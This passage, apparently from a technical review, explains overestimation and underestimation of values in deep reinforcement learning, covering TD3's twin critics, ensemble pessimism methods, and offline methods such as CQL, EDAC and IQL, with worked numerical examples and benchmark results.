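Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1, so that only the final layer set the size of the values. In the finger task, this stopped the divergence completely, even after 100,000 initial updates. Across a suite of control tasks, the modified SAC with 8 updates per step had a mean score similar to that of standard SAC with 32 updates and periodic resets, which erase the networks' weights and retrain them from the buffer. Going from 8 to 32 updates made the modified agent slightly worse, and resetting the actor recovered much of the loss. Value divergence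 was therefore a large part of the problem, and the actor accounted for some of the rest.

Voelcker and colleagues, a group with the same two lead authors, looked more directly at actions the agent had not tried. They trained TD3 on a simulated dog learning to walk and set aside 5 per cent of its transitions for validation. At intervals they reset the simulator to each saved state, took the current policy's action and recorded what happened. The critic's loss was higher on the validation transitions than on its training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. The test used one update per step, so the gap doesn't require a high ratio of updates to steps. But overestimation grew as they raised that ratio from 1 to 8 and 16. New data kept the values from diverging completely, though severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

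MAD-TD makes up for the missing experience with a learned model of the environment. In each training batch, it replaces 5 per cent of the transitions with simulated ones that start from the same states but use the actor's current action, with the model predicting the reward and next state. This closed the gap between the loss on validation transitions and the loss on the current policy's actions, and the early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, more updates now improved performance or kept it steady, whereas without the simulated data they had left it flat or made it worse.

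In a control experiment where the model simulated random actions, performance fell almost to that of the agent without simulated data. The critic's gains therefore came mainly from simulated data on the actions the actor was currently likely to choose. The accuracy of the simulated rewards also depends on the model. Shrinking the model made the results steadily worse, although even small models gave some benefit.

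The form of the target can affect overestimation separately from the number of updates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) tests a deep version of Double Q-learning on Atari games, normally with one update for every eight environment steps. When updated twice as often, the method scored lower but still overestimated less than Double DQN, an earlier method that takes its second estimate from the target network.

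In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs by training SAC with very wide critics and no normalisation. They stopped a run when its loss or the size of its values exploded. On the simulated HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, critics kept learning even when most of their units were dormant, meaning they had stopped responding to inputs. Researchers often blame dormant units for failures at high update ratios.

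The early growth of the critic's values was a better predictor of which runs would explode first. It was already informative at step 15,000, when the values in runs that later exploded were typically less than a hundredth of the cut-off. With 4 updates per step, the prediction scored 0.98 on Ant and 0.78 on Walker2d, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, slowed the growth and prevented the explosions on Walker2d, but it also lowered the return, so stable values don't guarantee a better policy. Bu and colleagues measured the size of the values without comparing them with actual returns, so growth alone doesn't show how much a critic overestimates.

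### Training on a fixed dataset

In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment during training. It may come to prefer an action that is not in the dataset, but it cannot try that action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and trace them to three causes.

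- **Absent data.** If the dataset has nothing close to the actor's action in the next state, the critic's estimate for it can be arbitrarily wrong.
- **Too few outcomes.** Suppose an action leads to a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the dataset contains one attempt, which went well. The critic learns a value of 10 instead of 5. In a deterministic environment, a single attempt would have been enough.
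- **The wrong emphasis.** The training loss gives most weight to the transitions that are most common in the dataset, and the current policy may depend on rare ones.

One study tested DDPG on Hopper with three kinds of data. The first was everything another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps with a lot of exploration noise, and the second was a million transitions from a trained expert. The third was a growing buffer that two DDPG agents trained on at the same time, though only one of them acted in the environment.

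The agent that didn't act performed much worse in every trial of this last test, and its values diverged while the other agent's remained stable. Both used the same algorithm and the same data, so the difference came from which agent had tried its own actions in the environment. Training on the diverse dataset also led to unstable values and poor performance. With expert data, the agent failed to learn. The critic extrapolated high values for actions the expert would not have taken, and the agent soon chose them.

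Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that the same extrapolation can be useful in online learning. The agent tries an unfamiliar action because its value is overestimated, and the resulting experience corrects the estimate. Without new data, the error is permanent. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still treats this as a central difficulty of the offline setting. In its analysis, the error at one state and action includes the discounted error at the next, and no new rewards arrive to stop the error from propagating.

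Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found that their algorithm, BCQ, gave stable value estimates and better policies in tests. BCQ keeps the actor close to the actions in the dataset, as many conservative offline methods do, but it also makes the critic's target more pessimistic, so the constraint on actions may not explain all of the improvement. The gains were also limited. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), where all the data came from a single policy, standard off-policy methods did poorly, and even methods designed for fixed datasets did not outperform that policy.

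## Twin critics and the other parts of TD3

Overestimation arises because the same errors influence both which action the agent picks and what value it assigns to that action. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt separated the two steps by choosing the action with one estimate and taking its value from another. TD3 came out of an attempt to apply this idea to actor-critic training.

### One estimate chooses, the other evaluates

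Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 9, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. B looks better only when A's estimate is 9 and B's is 10, which happens a quarter of the time. The highest estimate averages 10.25, which is 0.25 too high. If we still choose the action with the highest estimate but take its value from a second, independent set of estimates, the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 = 9.75, which is 0.25 too low.

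Van Hasselt proved that this double estimator never overestimates on average. An independent, unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value averages to its true value, which can't exceed the value of the best action. The bias is zero if the agent always chooses one of the best actions, as it must when all actions are equally good. The ordinary maximum is most biased in that case.

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values, Q_A and Q_B. For each transition the program picks one at random to update. If it picks Q_A, it finds the action a* with the highest Q_A in the next state and moves Q_A(s, a) towards

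r + γQ_B(s′, a*)

The roles swap when the agent picks Q_B. The tables have to learn from separate experience, because a lucky reward that entered both would make both overrate the same action. The agent can still act on the average of the two tables, which uses all its data.

Van Hasselt tested double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets that lose about 5 cents per dollar on average and an option to stop playing for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued the bets at more than $22 with one learning-rate schedule and at nearly $10 with a better one. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, it also collected much more reward than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate.

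### Why this is hard to copy with an actor

In Double DQN, the deep version of Double Q-learning that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari, the current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it. They acknowledged that this doesn't fully separate the two steps, since the target network is an older copy of the current one and has many of the same errors. In the tests reported in *Deep Double Q-learning*, Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games.

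The equivalent target for an actor-critic method is y = r + γQ′(s′, π(s′)). It differs from DDPG's target only in using the current actor instead of the actor's target copy. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it overestimated about as much as DDPG did. The actor changes slowly, so the current and target actors output almost the same action, and the current and target critics give it almost the same value. Their target networks moved 0.5 per cent of the way toward the current networks at each update, so the target weights lagged by about 200 updates on average. The Atari agents kept their target networks fixed for 7,500 updates at a time, and even that did not remove the bias.

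Fujimoto and colleagues also tried two complete actor-critic pairs. Each actor follows its own critic, and each critic's target uses the other critic:

y₁ = r + γQ₂′(s′, π₁(s′))
y₂ = r + γQ₁′(s′, π₂(s′))

This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. The critics train on the same buffer and each appears in the other's target, so they come to share errors. In some states, Q₂'s estimate for the first actor's action is even higher than Q₁'s. Q₁'s estimate for that action is generally already too high, so using Q₂ instead makes the target worse in those states.

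*Deep Double Q-learning* measured how much the separation matters in Atari. With two output heads on one shared network, the method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. Two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often to below the actual returns, and giving each network its own replay buffer lowered them again. These further reductions did not improve the scores. On an aggregate of scores relative to human play, the shared network beat Double DQN by 31 per cent and the separate networks beat it by 23 per cent. Separate buffers made the separate networks perform substantially worse.

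### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues responded by using the first critic's estimate as a cap on the second's. The target becomes

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

If r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the two critics' estimates are 50 and 47, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.53, compared with 50.5 from the first critic alone. When the second estimate is higher, the target is the same as with the first critic alone, so taking the minimum can lower a target but never raise it.

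This is called clipped double Q-learning. To save computation, TD3 has only one actor, trained on Q₁, and both critics learn the same target. *Deep Double Q-learning* points out that this is quite far from the original double Q-learning. The critics also train on the same batches and evaluate the same action, so the design no longer keeps their errors independent.

Taking the minimum of the two critics has an effect only while they differ. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for values stored in tables, the method converges to the optimal values under standard conditions. Both tables move towards the same target, so each update multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, only 0.5 per cent of the difference is left after 50 updates. Once the tables match, the method is ordinary Q-learning. Neural critics can continue to differ because they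 start from different random weights and generalise differently from the same data.

### The full update

TD3 stands for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. With the original settings, training works as follows.

1. **Act and store.** The agent takes random actions for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task. After that it takes the actor's action plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and stores the transition.
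2. **Pick the next actions.** The program draws 100 transitions. For each one, the target actor outputs an action for the next state, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5. It also keeps the result within the range of possible actions.
3. **Form the target.** It computes y with the lower of the two target critics' estimates. If the episode ended in failure, y is just r. If the episode only ran out of time, the estimate for the next state stays in.
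4. **Fit both critics** to y.
5. **Move the actor, every second time.** The actor takes a step along the gradient of Q₁, and all three target networks move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current networks.

The delay in step 5 lets training reduce the critics' errors before each actor update. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to limit the errors more, but they trained the critics only once per environment step, so a longer delay would have left the actor with too little training.

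The noise in step 2 is called target policy smoothing. It is meant to reduce narrow peaks in the critic, which a deterministic actor can exploit. Suppose the critic's error is shaped like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the action. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shrinks its peak to 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.2²), or 24 per cent of its original height. An error ten times as wide keeps 93 per cent, so smoothing does little about broad errors. Each target uses only one random draw, so the averaging happens over many batches. Smoothing also lowers the value of actions that are good only if executed exactly, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider an advantage because it favours safer policies.

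TD3 is still in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* uses it to control a pipeline-tracking vehicle, with all three parts and the original two-to-one delay. *FastTD3* (2025) trains simulated humanoids with TD3, using many parallel simulations, large batches and critics that predict a whole distribution of returns. The minimum of the two critics has to be redefined when they predict distributions instead of single values. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) compares the means of the two distributions and uses the whole distribution with the lower mean in the target.

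### How far the minimum lowers the target

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2

Let X and Y be two critics' estimates for the same action, normally distributed with the same mean, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Their difference is normal with mean zero and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so half the distance averages

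σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

and the expected minimum lies this far below the mean. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, use a more general formula for critics with different means and amounts of noise. It reduces to this one when both are equal.

In TD3 the actor maximizes only the first critic's estimate, so its choice of action depends directly on the first critic's error but not the second's. In the earlier example with one continuous action, the true value was −½ka² and the critic's error was ga, so the actor chose a = g/k. Suppose the second critic's error is g₂a, where g₂ has the same variance as g and correlation ρ with it. At the actor's choice, the first critic is too high by g²/k and the second has an error of gg₂/k. The last column of the table shows the average of the lower of these two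 errors, for k = 2 and σ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Distance of the minimum below the mean, for σ = 1 | Average error of the minimum in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.50 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics removes almost all of the bias when the critics are independent, but only a fifth of it when their correlation is 0.9. The actor follows the first critic, so the minimum doesn't change the actor's choice here. It only keeps some of the overestimation out of the next targets.

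Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates protects against overestimation only when the critics disagree. If both are 5 too high for an action, the lower estimate is also 5 too high. TD3 trains both critics on the same data and targets, so any error in those, including a wrong reward, pushes both critics in the same direction. Saglam and colleagues nevertheless expect only a weak or moderate correlation between the critics, because delaying the actor's updates loosens the link between them. However, *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) found that networks in an ensemble can develop very similar internal representations, and that performance declined when they did. It proposed five training penalties to keep the representations different.

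### What each part contributed

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues removed or replaced TD3's parts one at a time on four simulated robots with given rewards. The returns below are averaged over the last ten evaluations of ten trials of a million steps each. The two variants that replaced the minimum kept the delay and the smoothing.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
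| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double DQN's target instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Two actor-critic pairs instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| None of the three parts | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
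| Only the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Removing the minimum reduced the return by 80 per cent on Ant and by about 44 per cent on both Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah the return rose by 260, but this is probably noise. TD3's best returns there had a standard deviation of 859 across trials, so the average of ten trials is uncertain by about 270. The minimum therefore does not seem to have helped on HalfCheetah when the other parts were present.

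How much taking the minimum helped also depended on the other parts. Adding it alone raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819, close to the full algorithm's. On Hopper, adding it alone raised the return by almost nothing, but removing it from the full algorithm cut the return by nearly half. On HalfCheetah, adding it alone lowered the return by 23 per cent, and the best version used Double DQN's target, which hardly reduces overestimation. Delayed updates and smoothing mattered most on Hopper, where removing either cut the return by more than a quarter.

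*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) offers a possible explanation for such differences. It argues that overestimation can be harmless or even useful when actions differ greatly in value, for example in deterministic tasks with short horizons or few actions. Underestimation works better when actions have similar values, as in very noisy tasks with long horizons or many actions. This fits the theory of the bias, but it doesn't obviously explain the different results on these four robots, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six motors and only Walker2d benefited from the minimum.

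*Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (2024) changed only how TD3's target combines the two critics' estimates, comparing their minimum, average and maximum. Using the minimum gave the highest returns on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid within the training time. Taking the minimum therefore had a benefit beyond that of averaging two critics, though the paper also concludes that the best bias varies by environment.

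### When the estimates become too low

Fujimoto and colleagues knew that taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates could cause underestimation, but considered this far preferable to overestimation. The policy update moves the actor towards overrated actions and away from underrated ones, so in their view it spreads overestimates but not underestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues similarly that underestimation may slow the policy's improvement, while overestimation drives the actor towards actions that only look good.

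The argument for preferring underestimates to overestimates is strongest when the critic underrates an action by chance and other good actions are available. It is weaker for the bias from taking the minimum of the two critics, because that bias lowers the estimated value of the action the actor has chosen, and so lowers the target. Underestimates are also harder to correct through experience, because the agent may never try an underrated action.

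The size of the reduction also differs between states. With ρ = 0.5, taking the minimum lowers a state's estimated value by 0.4 on average if the standard deviation of the critics' noise is 1, and by 1.2 if it is 3. If two states are equally good, the agent will therefore prefer the one whose value its critics estimate with less noise. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this a second benefit because it leads to safer policy updates, though it can also discourage exploration.

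Whether a target ends up too high or too low depends on the balance between two effects. Suppose each critic is too high by ε on average for the actor's action. Saglam and colleagues show that the minimum is too low on average if

σ > ε√(π/(1 − ρ))

With ε = 0.3 and σ = 1, the minimum is too low whenever ρ is below about 0.72. It is 0.1 too low at ρ = 0.5 and 0.12 too high at ρ = 0.9. If nothing else changes, bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 turns these into errors of about −10 and +12. The same algorithm can therefore heavily underestimate or overestimate, depending on how much its critics agree.

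Saglam and colleagues then measured TD3's bias on simulated control tasks by comparing the critics' average estimates with the returns of 1,000 episodes. The critics overestimated at first and later underestimated. On Ant, the underestimation kept growing as the policy improved, but on Humanoid and two other tasks it levelled off once the actual values stopped rising. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to rewards that vary more as the agent explores, which makes the value estimates noisier.

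Their remedy is to add a third critic. The target uses either the third critic's estimate or the higher of the other two, whichever is lower. For three independent, equally noisy normal estimates, this is on average 0.28σ below the mean, exactly half as far as the minimum of two. In their own tests, it improved on TD3 on all 12 tasks. *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) instead chooses the next action from a restricted set of candidates, and its analysis shows that the underestimation shrinks as the set gets smaller.

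Underestimation can slow learning. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can also create several fixed points, meaning sets of values that further training leaves unchanged, and that some of these are not optimal.

For example, suppose an agent in a single state can exit for a reward of 90 or stay for a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. Each time the program computes a target, it adds a new normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to each value estimate. If the estimates start near zero, exiting looks best, and the value of the state rises to about 90. Staying then seems to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, so the noise makes the choice almost random. Double Q-learning averages over both choices, and the value of the state settles at about 90.1. With the same noise, the upward bias of ordinary Q-learning keeps raising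 the value until staying is clearly better, and the value reaches 100.

*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), citing work by Abliz and Ying from 2022, likewise notes that the underestimation in Double Q-learning can slow learning and reduce performance more than overestimation does. Earlier researchers had suggested that taking the minimum of two critics was one reason why a version of SAC for discrete actions did badly on Atari. But *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) changed how the method handles entropy and found that, with this change, taking the minimum did not reduce the scores. Both its one-critic and its two-critic versions did substantially better than the method designed to avoid the minimum.

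The minimum may also matter less when the critic network is more stable. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) compared ways of regularising SAC across many tasks and found significant gains from replacing the minimum with general network regularisation. In agents that already had such regularisation, adding methods aimed specifically at overestimation often significantly worsened performance.

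## Ensembles, adjustable pessimism and the cost of underestimation

When a target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, the gap between them decides how cautious it is. Many later methods make the level of caution adjustable. They train several critics and subtract a margin that grows with the critics' disagreement:

y = r + γ(μ − βσ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates for the next action, and β sets the level of pessimism.

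Taking the minimum of two critics is the same as using μ − βσ with β = 1 because, as Zhang and colleagues show, the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. If the estimates are 50 and 47, then μ = 48.5 and σ = 1.5, so β = 1 gives 47, the lower estimate. With the same estimates, β = 0.5 gives 47.75, β = 2 gives 45.5, and β = −1 gives 50, the higher estimate. The equivalence requires the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of critics. The sample version divides by one less, which makes σ 2.12 here, so β = 1 would give 46.38.

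The minimum of the critics' estimates becomes more pessimistic as critics are added. For independent, equally noisy normal estimates, it is on average 0.56 noise standard deviations below the mean with two critics, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The margin βσ hardly grows beyond a few critics, but σ becomes a more reliable measure of their disagreement.

However, disagreement among the critics is only a proxy for their error. Neither the minimum nor the margin can remove an error that all the critics share, such as one in the reward.

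### Larger ensembles and dropped quantiles

Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for tasks with a few discrete actions. It takes the lowest of N estimates for each action, then uses the highest of these in the target:

y = r + γ max over a′ of [min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Suppose three networks estimate the value of action A at 12, 8 and 9, and of action B at 10, 9.5 and 10.5. The lowest estimates are 8 for A and 9.5 for B, and the target uses the larger of these, 9.5. Ordinary Q-learning with the first network would have used 12. The number of networks, N, controls the pessimism. With N = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and with a large N it underestimates.

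REDQ (randomised ensembled double Q-learning), by Chen and colleagues in 2021, separates ensemble size from the level of pessimism. It typically trains ten critics, but for each update it draws two at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This lowers the target about as much as TD3's minimum does. The actor follows the average of all ten critics, which reduces the error it can exploit. In the earlier example with one continuous action, the expected gap was σ²/k, where σ² was the variance of the error in the critic's slope. Averaging ten critics with independent errors divides that variance by ten, so the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the slope errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap falls only to 0.275.

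TQC (truncated quantile critics), by Kuznetsov and colleagues in 2020, trains critics that each predict a distribution of returns as a list of values. It pools the lists from all the critics, drops the highest values and builds every critic's training target from the rest. Suppose one critic predicts 40, 45, 50, 55 and 70, and another predicts 42, 46, 49, 54 and 60. The average of all ten values is 51.1, and it falls to 47.6 without the top two. Dropping more values makes the target more pessimistic, in finer steps than taking the minimum over more critics.

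*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) still uses this method, drawing samples from two critics and discarding a fixed percentage of the highest before forming the target. But a high value in a return distribution can come from chance in the environment instead of critic error. If an action returns 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0, its average return is 10, but dropping the top tenth of a perfectly accurate distribution gives a target of 0.

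### Tuning β during training

The best β differs between tasks and may change as the critics improve, so some methods adjust it automatically. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), by Moskovitz and colleagues in 2021, uses a bandit algorithm that picks β from a short list for each episode and learns which values lead to higher returns. Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), by Cetin and Celiktutan in 2023, estimates the critic's bias and adjusts β to bring the average bias to zero.

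TOP optimises the return, which is the quantity that matters, but each episode gives only one noisy measurement of it, and a change in β affects the policy gradually. GPL gets a more direct signal about the critic, but a critic with no average bias can still mislead the actor, as in the earlier continuous example.

### Results from 2026

*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) subtracts an extra penalty from the minimum, so the target is r + γ(min Q − ασ). With two critics, the minimum is already μ − σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their estimates, so the penalised value is μ − (1 + α)σ. The paper's best overall setting, α = 0.2, is equivalent to β = 1.2 in μ − βσ. The experiment tests whether TD3 and SAC would benefit from slightly more pessimism.

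On six simulated robots, with five runs each, the reported gains averaged 18.5 per cent over TD3 and 18.8 per cent over SAC. The gain over TD3 came mostly from Ant, where the score rose from 3,800 to 6,400, and HalfCheetah, where it rose from 9,600 to 12,500. TD3's scores on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 5,700, roughly what four runs near 12,000 and one near zero would produce. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by preventing occasional failures, and five runs are too few to measure well how often those occur.

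The gain over SAC is less certain. The published scores for the six tasks imply an average gain of about 11 per cent at α = 0.2 and a loss of about 5 per cent at α = 1, whereas the paper reports gains of 18.8 and 14 per cent. On Ant, adding the penalty to SAC lowered the score from 6,300 to 4,500 at α = 0.2. Soffair and Katz also tested the penalty on fixed datasets and found that it reduced the critics' disagreement. They didn't compare the critics' estimates with actual returns, so the results don't show whether overestimation fell.

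Özalp's Stochastic Actor-Critic (STAC) uses a single critic that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, σ, for each action. Here σ measures how much the target varies between updates because of randomness in the environment and changes in the actor, rather than how much several critics disagree. STAC subtracts βσ in both the critic's target and the actor's objective. To stabilise the networks, it uses layer normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training.

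Özalp tested different values of β on nine tasks and found that the best value ranged from 0 to 0.5. Four of the tasks show this pattern. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results from near the end of five training runs.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 13,385 | 7,603 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,278 | 6,931 |
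| LunarLander | 266 | 157 | −78 |

The critic tended to overestimate where low values of β did badly and to underestimate where high values did badly. The results for HalfCheetah and Hopper also match Fujimoto and colleagues' tests of TD3, in which taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates helped on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

With the best β for each task, STAC outscored SAC and a distributional version of SAC on four of the nine tasks. On eight tasks, it beat a version with two critics and the ordinary minimum. Part of that advantage came from choosing β separately for each task. With β = 0.125 on every task, STAC would have beaten the two-critic version on five tasks, and with β = 0.25 on only four. Özalp describes the sensitivity to β as the method's main bottleneck.

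*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty random. Its method, CWAC, has two critics that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, σ. It subtracts |ε|σ from each mean, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.8, so the penalty averages about 0.71σ. The target uses the lower of the two penalised values. CWAC also gives less weight to transitions with high σ, so that unreliable targets influence the critics less.

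Over ten runs per task, CWAC's average return was 40 per cent higher than SAC's on six Gym tasks and 38 per cent higher on four PyBullet tasks. On 12 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, CWAC averaged 698 and SAC averaged 456. CWAC changes the loss, the weights and the target together, so these gains don't measure the effect of pessimism alone. In a separate test on Walker2d, removing the weighting by σ clearly lowered the return.

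Greater pessimism is not the only way to improve on SAC in these benchmarks. VIAC, a rival method in that comparison, makes value updates greedier, and it also beat SAC's average on all three groups of tasks. On the control suite's walker-run task, it scored 761 to CWAC's 547. Its return on Ant fell after 1.5 million steps, which Gao, Lai and colleagues attribute to its aggressive updates.

### Pessimism with fixed datasets

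The case for pessimism is stronger when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, because it can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. CQL, EDAC and IQL are widely used methods for this setting.

**CQL** (Conservative Q-Learning), by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers its estimates for actions the policy might choose and raises them for actions in the dataset. Let p(a) be the probability that the policy chooses an action in some state, d(a) the action's share of the data for that state, and α the weight of the added term. If the critic stores a separate value for every action, minimising ½d(a)(Q − y)² + α[p(a) − d(a)]Q gives

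Q(a) = y − α[p(a)/d(a) − 1]

Suppose α = 1, and an action makes up 20 per cent of the data but the policy chooses it 80 per cent of the time. CQL lowers its value by 3. If there is only one other action, its value rises by 0.75. Averaged over the policy's choices, the values fall by 2.25. CQL can therefore overestimate some actions in the data while keeping the policy's average value low. The usual version weights actions by the exponential of the critic's own estimates instead of p(a), so it penalises the highest estimates most.

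**EDAC** (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), by An and colleagues in 2021, uses the minimum of many critics' estimates and trains the critics to have different slopes, because critics that give similar values for the actions in the dataset may otherwise extrapolate in the same way. If two critics give the same value at a recorded action and both have a slope of 1, moving the action by 0.5 raises their minimum by 0.5. If the slopes are 1 and −1, the same move lowers the minimum by 0.5, which discourages the actor from moving away from the data. EDAC adds a loss term that penalises critics whose gradients with respect to the action point in similar directions. An and colleagues reported that EDAC needed as few as a tenth of the critics that a plain minimum required.

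**IQL** (Implicit Q-Learning), by Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, avoids evaluating the critic on actions outside the dataset. It trains a separate network V(s) on the critic's values for recorded actions, penalising underestimates more than overestimates. If two recorded actions are worth 0 and 10 and underestimates count nine times as much, V settles at 9 instead of the average of 5. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), which needs no action from the actor. The actor then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V. Some selection bias remains, because V gives more weight to recorded actions that the critic overrates.

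Zhang and colleagues report results on six datasets of a simulated ant navigating mazes. IQL averaged 63 out of 100, CQL 43, and TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the data, 27.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Instead of lowering the critic's estimates, an algorithm can limit how far the actor moves towards overrated actions. TD3+BC, by Fujimoto and Gu in 2021, penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. In the continuous example, the critic's estimate was −½ka² + ga. If the recorded action is 0, adding a penalty of ½ca² moves the actor's choice from g/k to g/(k + c), and the expected gap between the estimate and the true value falls to

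σ²/(k + c)

With k = 2, c = 2 and σ = 1, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The penalty has the same effect on the gap as a sharper peak in the true value. But if the recorded action is poor, the penalty also keeps the actor close to it.

When the agent can still collect data, the limit can apply to the new policy's distance from the previous one. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper bound on the critic's error after a policy update. The bound is the error on the previous targets plus terms that shrink when the new policy is close to the old one. They therefore penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between successive policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two normal policies with a standard deviation of 0.2 and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.125, and doubling the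 distance between the means quadruples it.

Their method, ECAC, adds this penalty to the minimum of two critics, and they report lower approximation error and higher returns on standard control tasks. However, the bound concerns only the distance between the critic and its bootstrapped target, which may itself be too high. Small policy steps help when new data corrects the critic before the actor reaches an overrated action, but if the critic's error persists, the actor can still eventually reach one.

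Zhang and colleagues combine pessimism with a limit on how far the action moves. Their method changes the action used in the target instead of penalising the critic's values. It starts from the actor's action and takes a step of set length in the direction that most increases μ − σ. This length shrinks to zero over training. They call the result a pessimistic auxiliary policy and also use it in training the actor. The table shows the critic's estimation error alongside the policy's score on two datasets, with the auxiliary policy added to TD3+BC.

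| Method | HalfCheetah error | HalfCheetah score | Large maze error | Large maze score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 132.9 | 48.3 | 110.9 | 0.2 |
| CQL | 36.2 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| TD3+BC with auxiliary policy | 17.5 | 46.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the auxiliary policy cut TD3+BC's value error by 87 per cent, but the score fell slightly. In the maze, CQL and the auxiliary policy had almost the same error, but the auxiliary policy's score was four times as high. A smaller value error therefore doesn't reliably mean a better policy. The full comparison lists identical scores for CQL and TD3+BC on four of nine walking datasets, which is unlikely for two different methods, so its CQL results call for some caution.

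### How pessimism can discourage exploration

When the agent collects its own data, a penalty on disagreement can keep it from trying good actions. Suppose every critic values action A at 10, while their estimates for action B, which is rare in the training data, have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. With β = 1, B's penalised value is 12 − 3 = 9, so the agent chooses A. The new data reduces the uncertainty about A, but the estimates for B still differ, so the penalty on B remains. If B's true value is 12, the agent may never learn that B is better.

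Gao, Lai and colleagues give a similar example, but their numbers don't produce the reversal they describe. The actions are worth 1 and 2, with critic errors of 0.01 and 0.1 and penalties of 0.01 and 0.5. Adding the errors and subtracting the penalties gives 1 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks higher. Its penalty would have to exceed 1.1 for the ranking to reverse.

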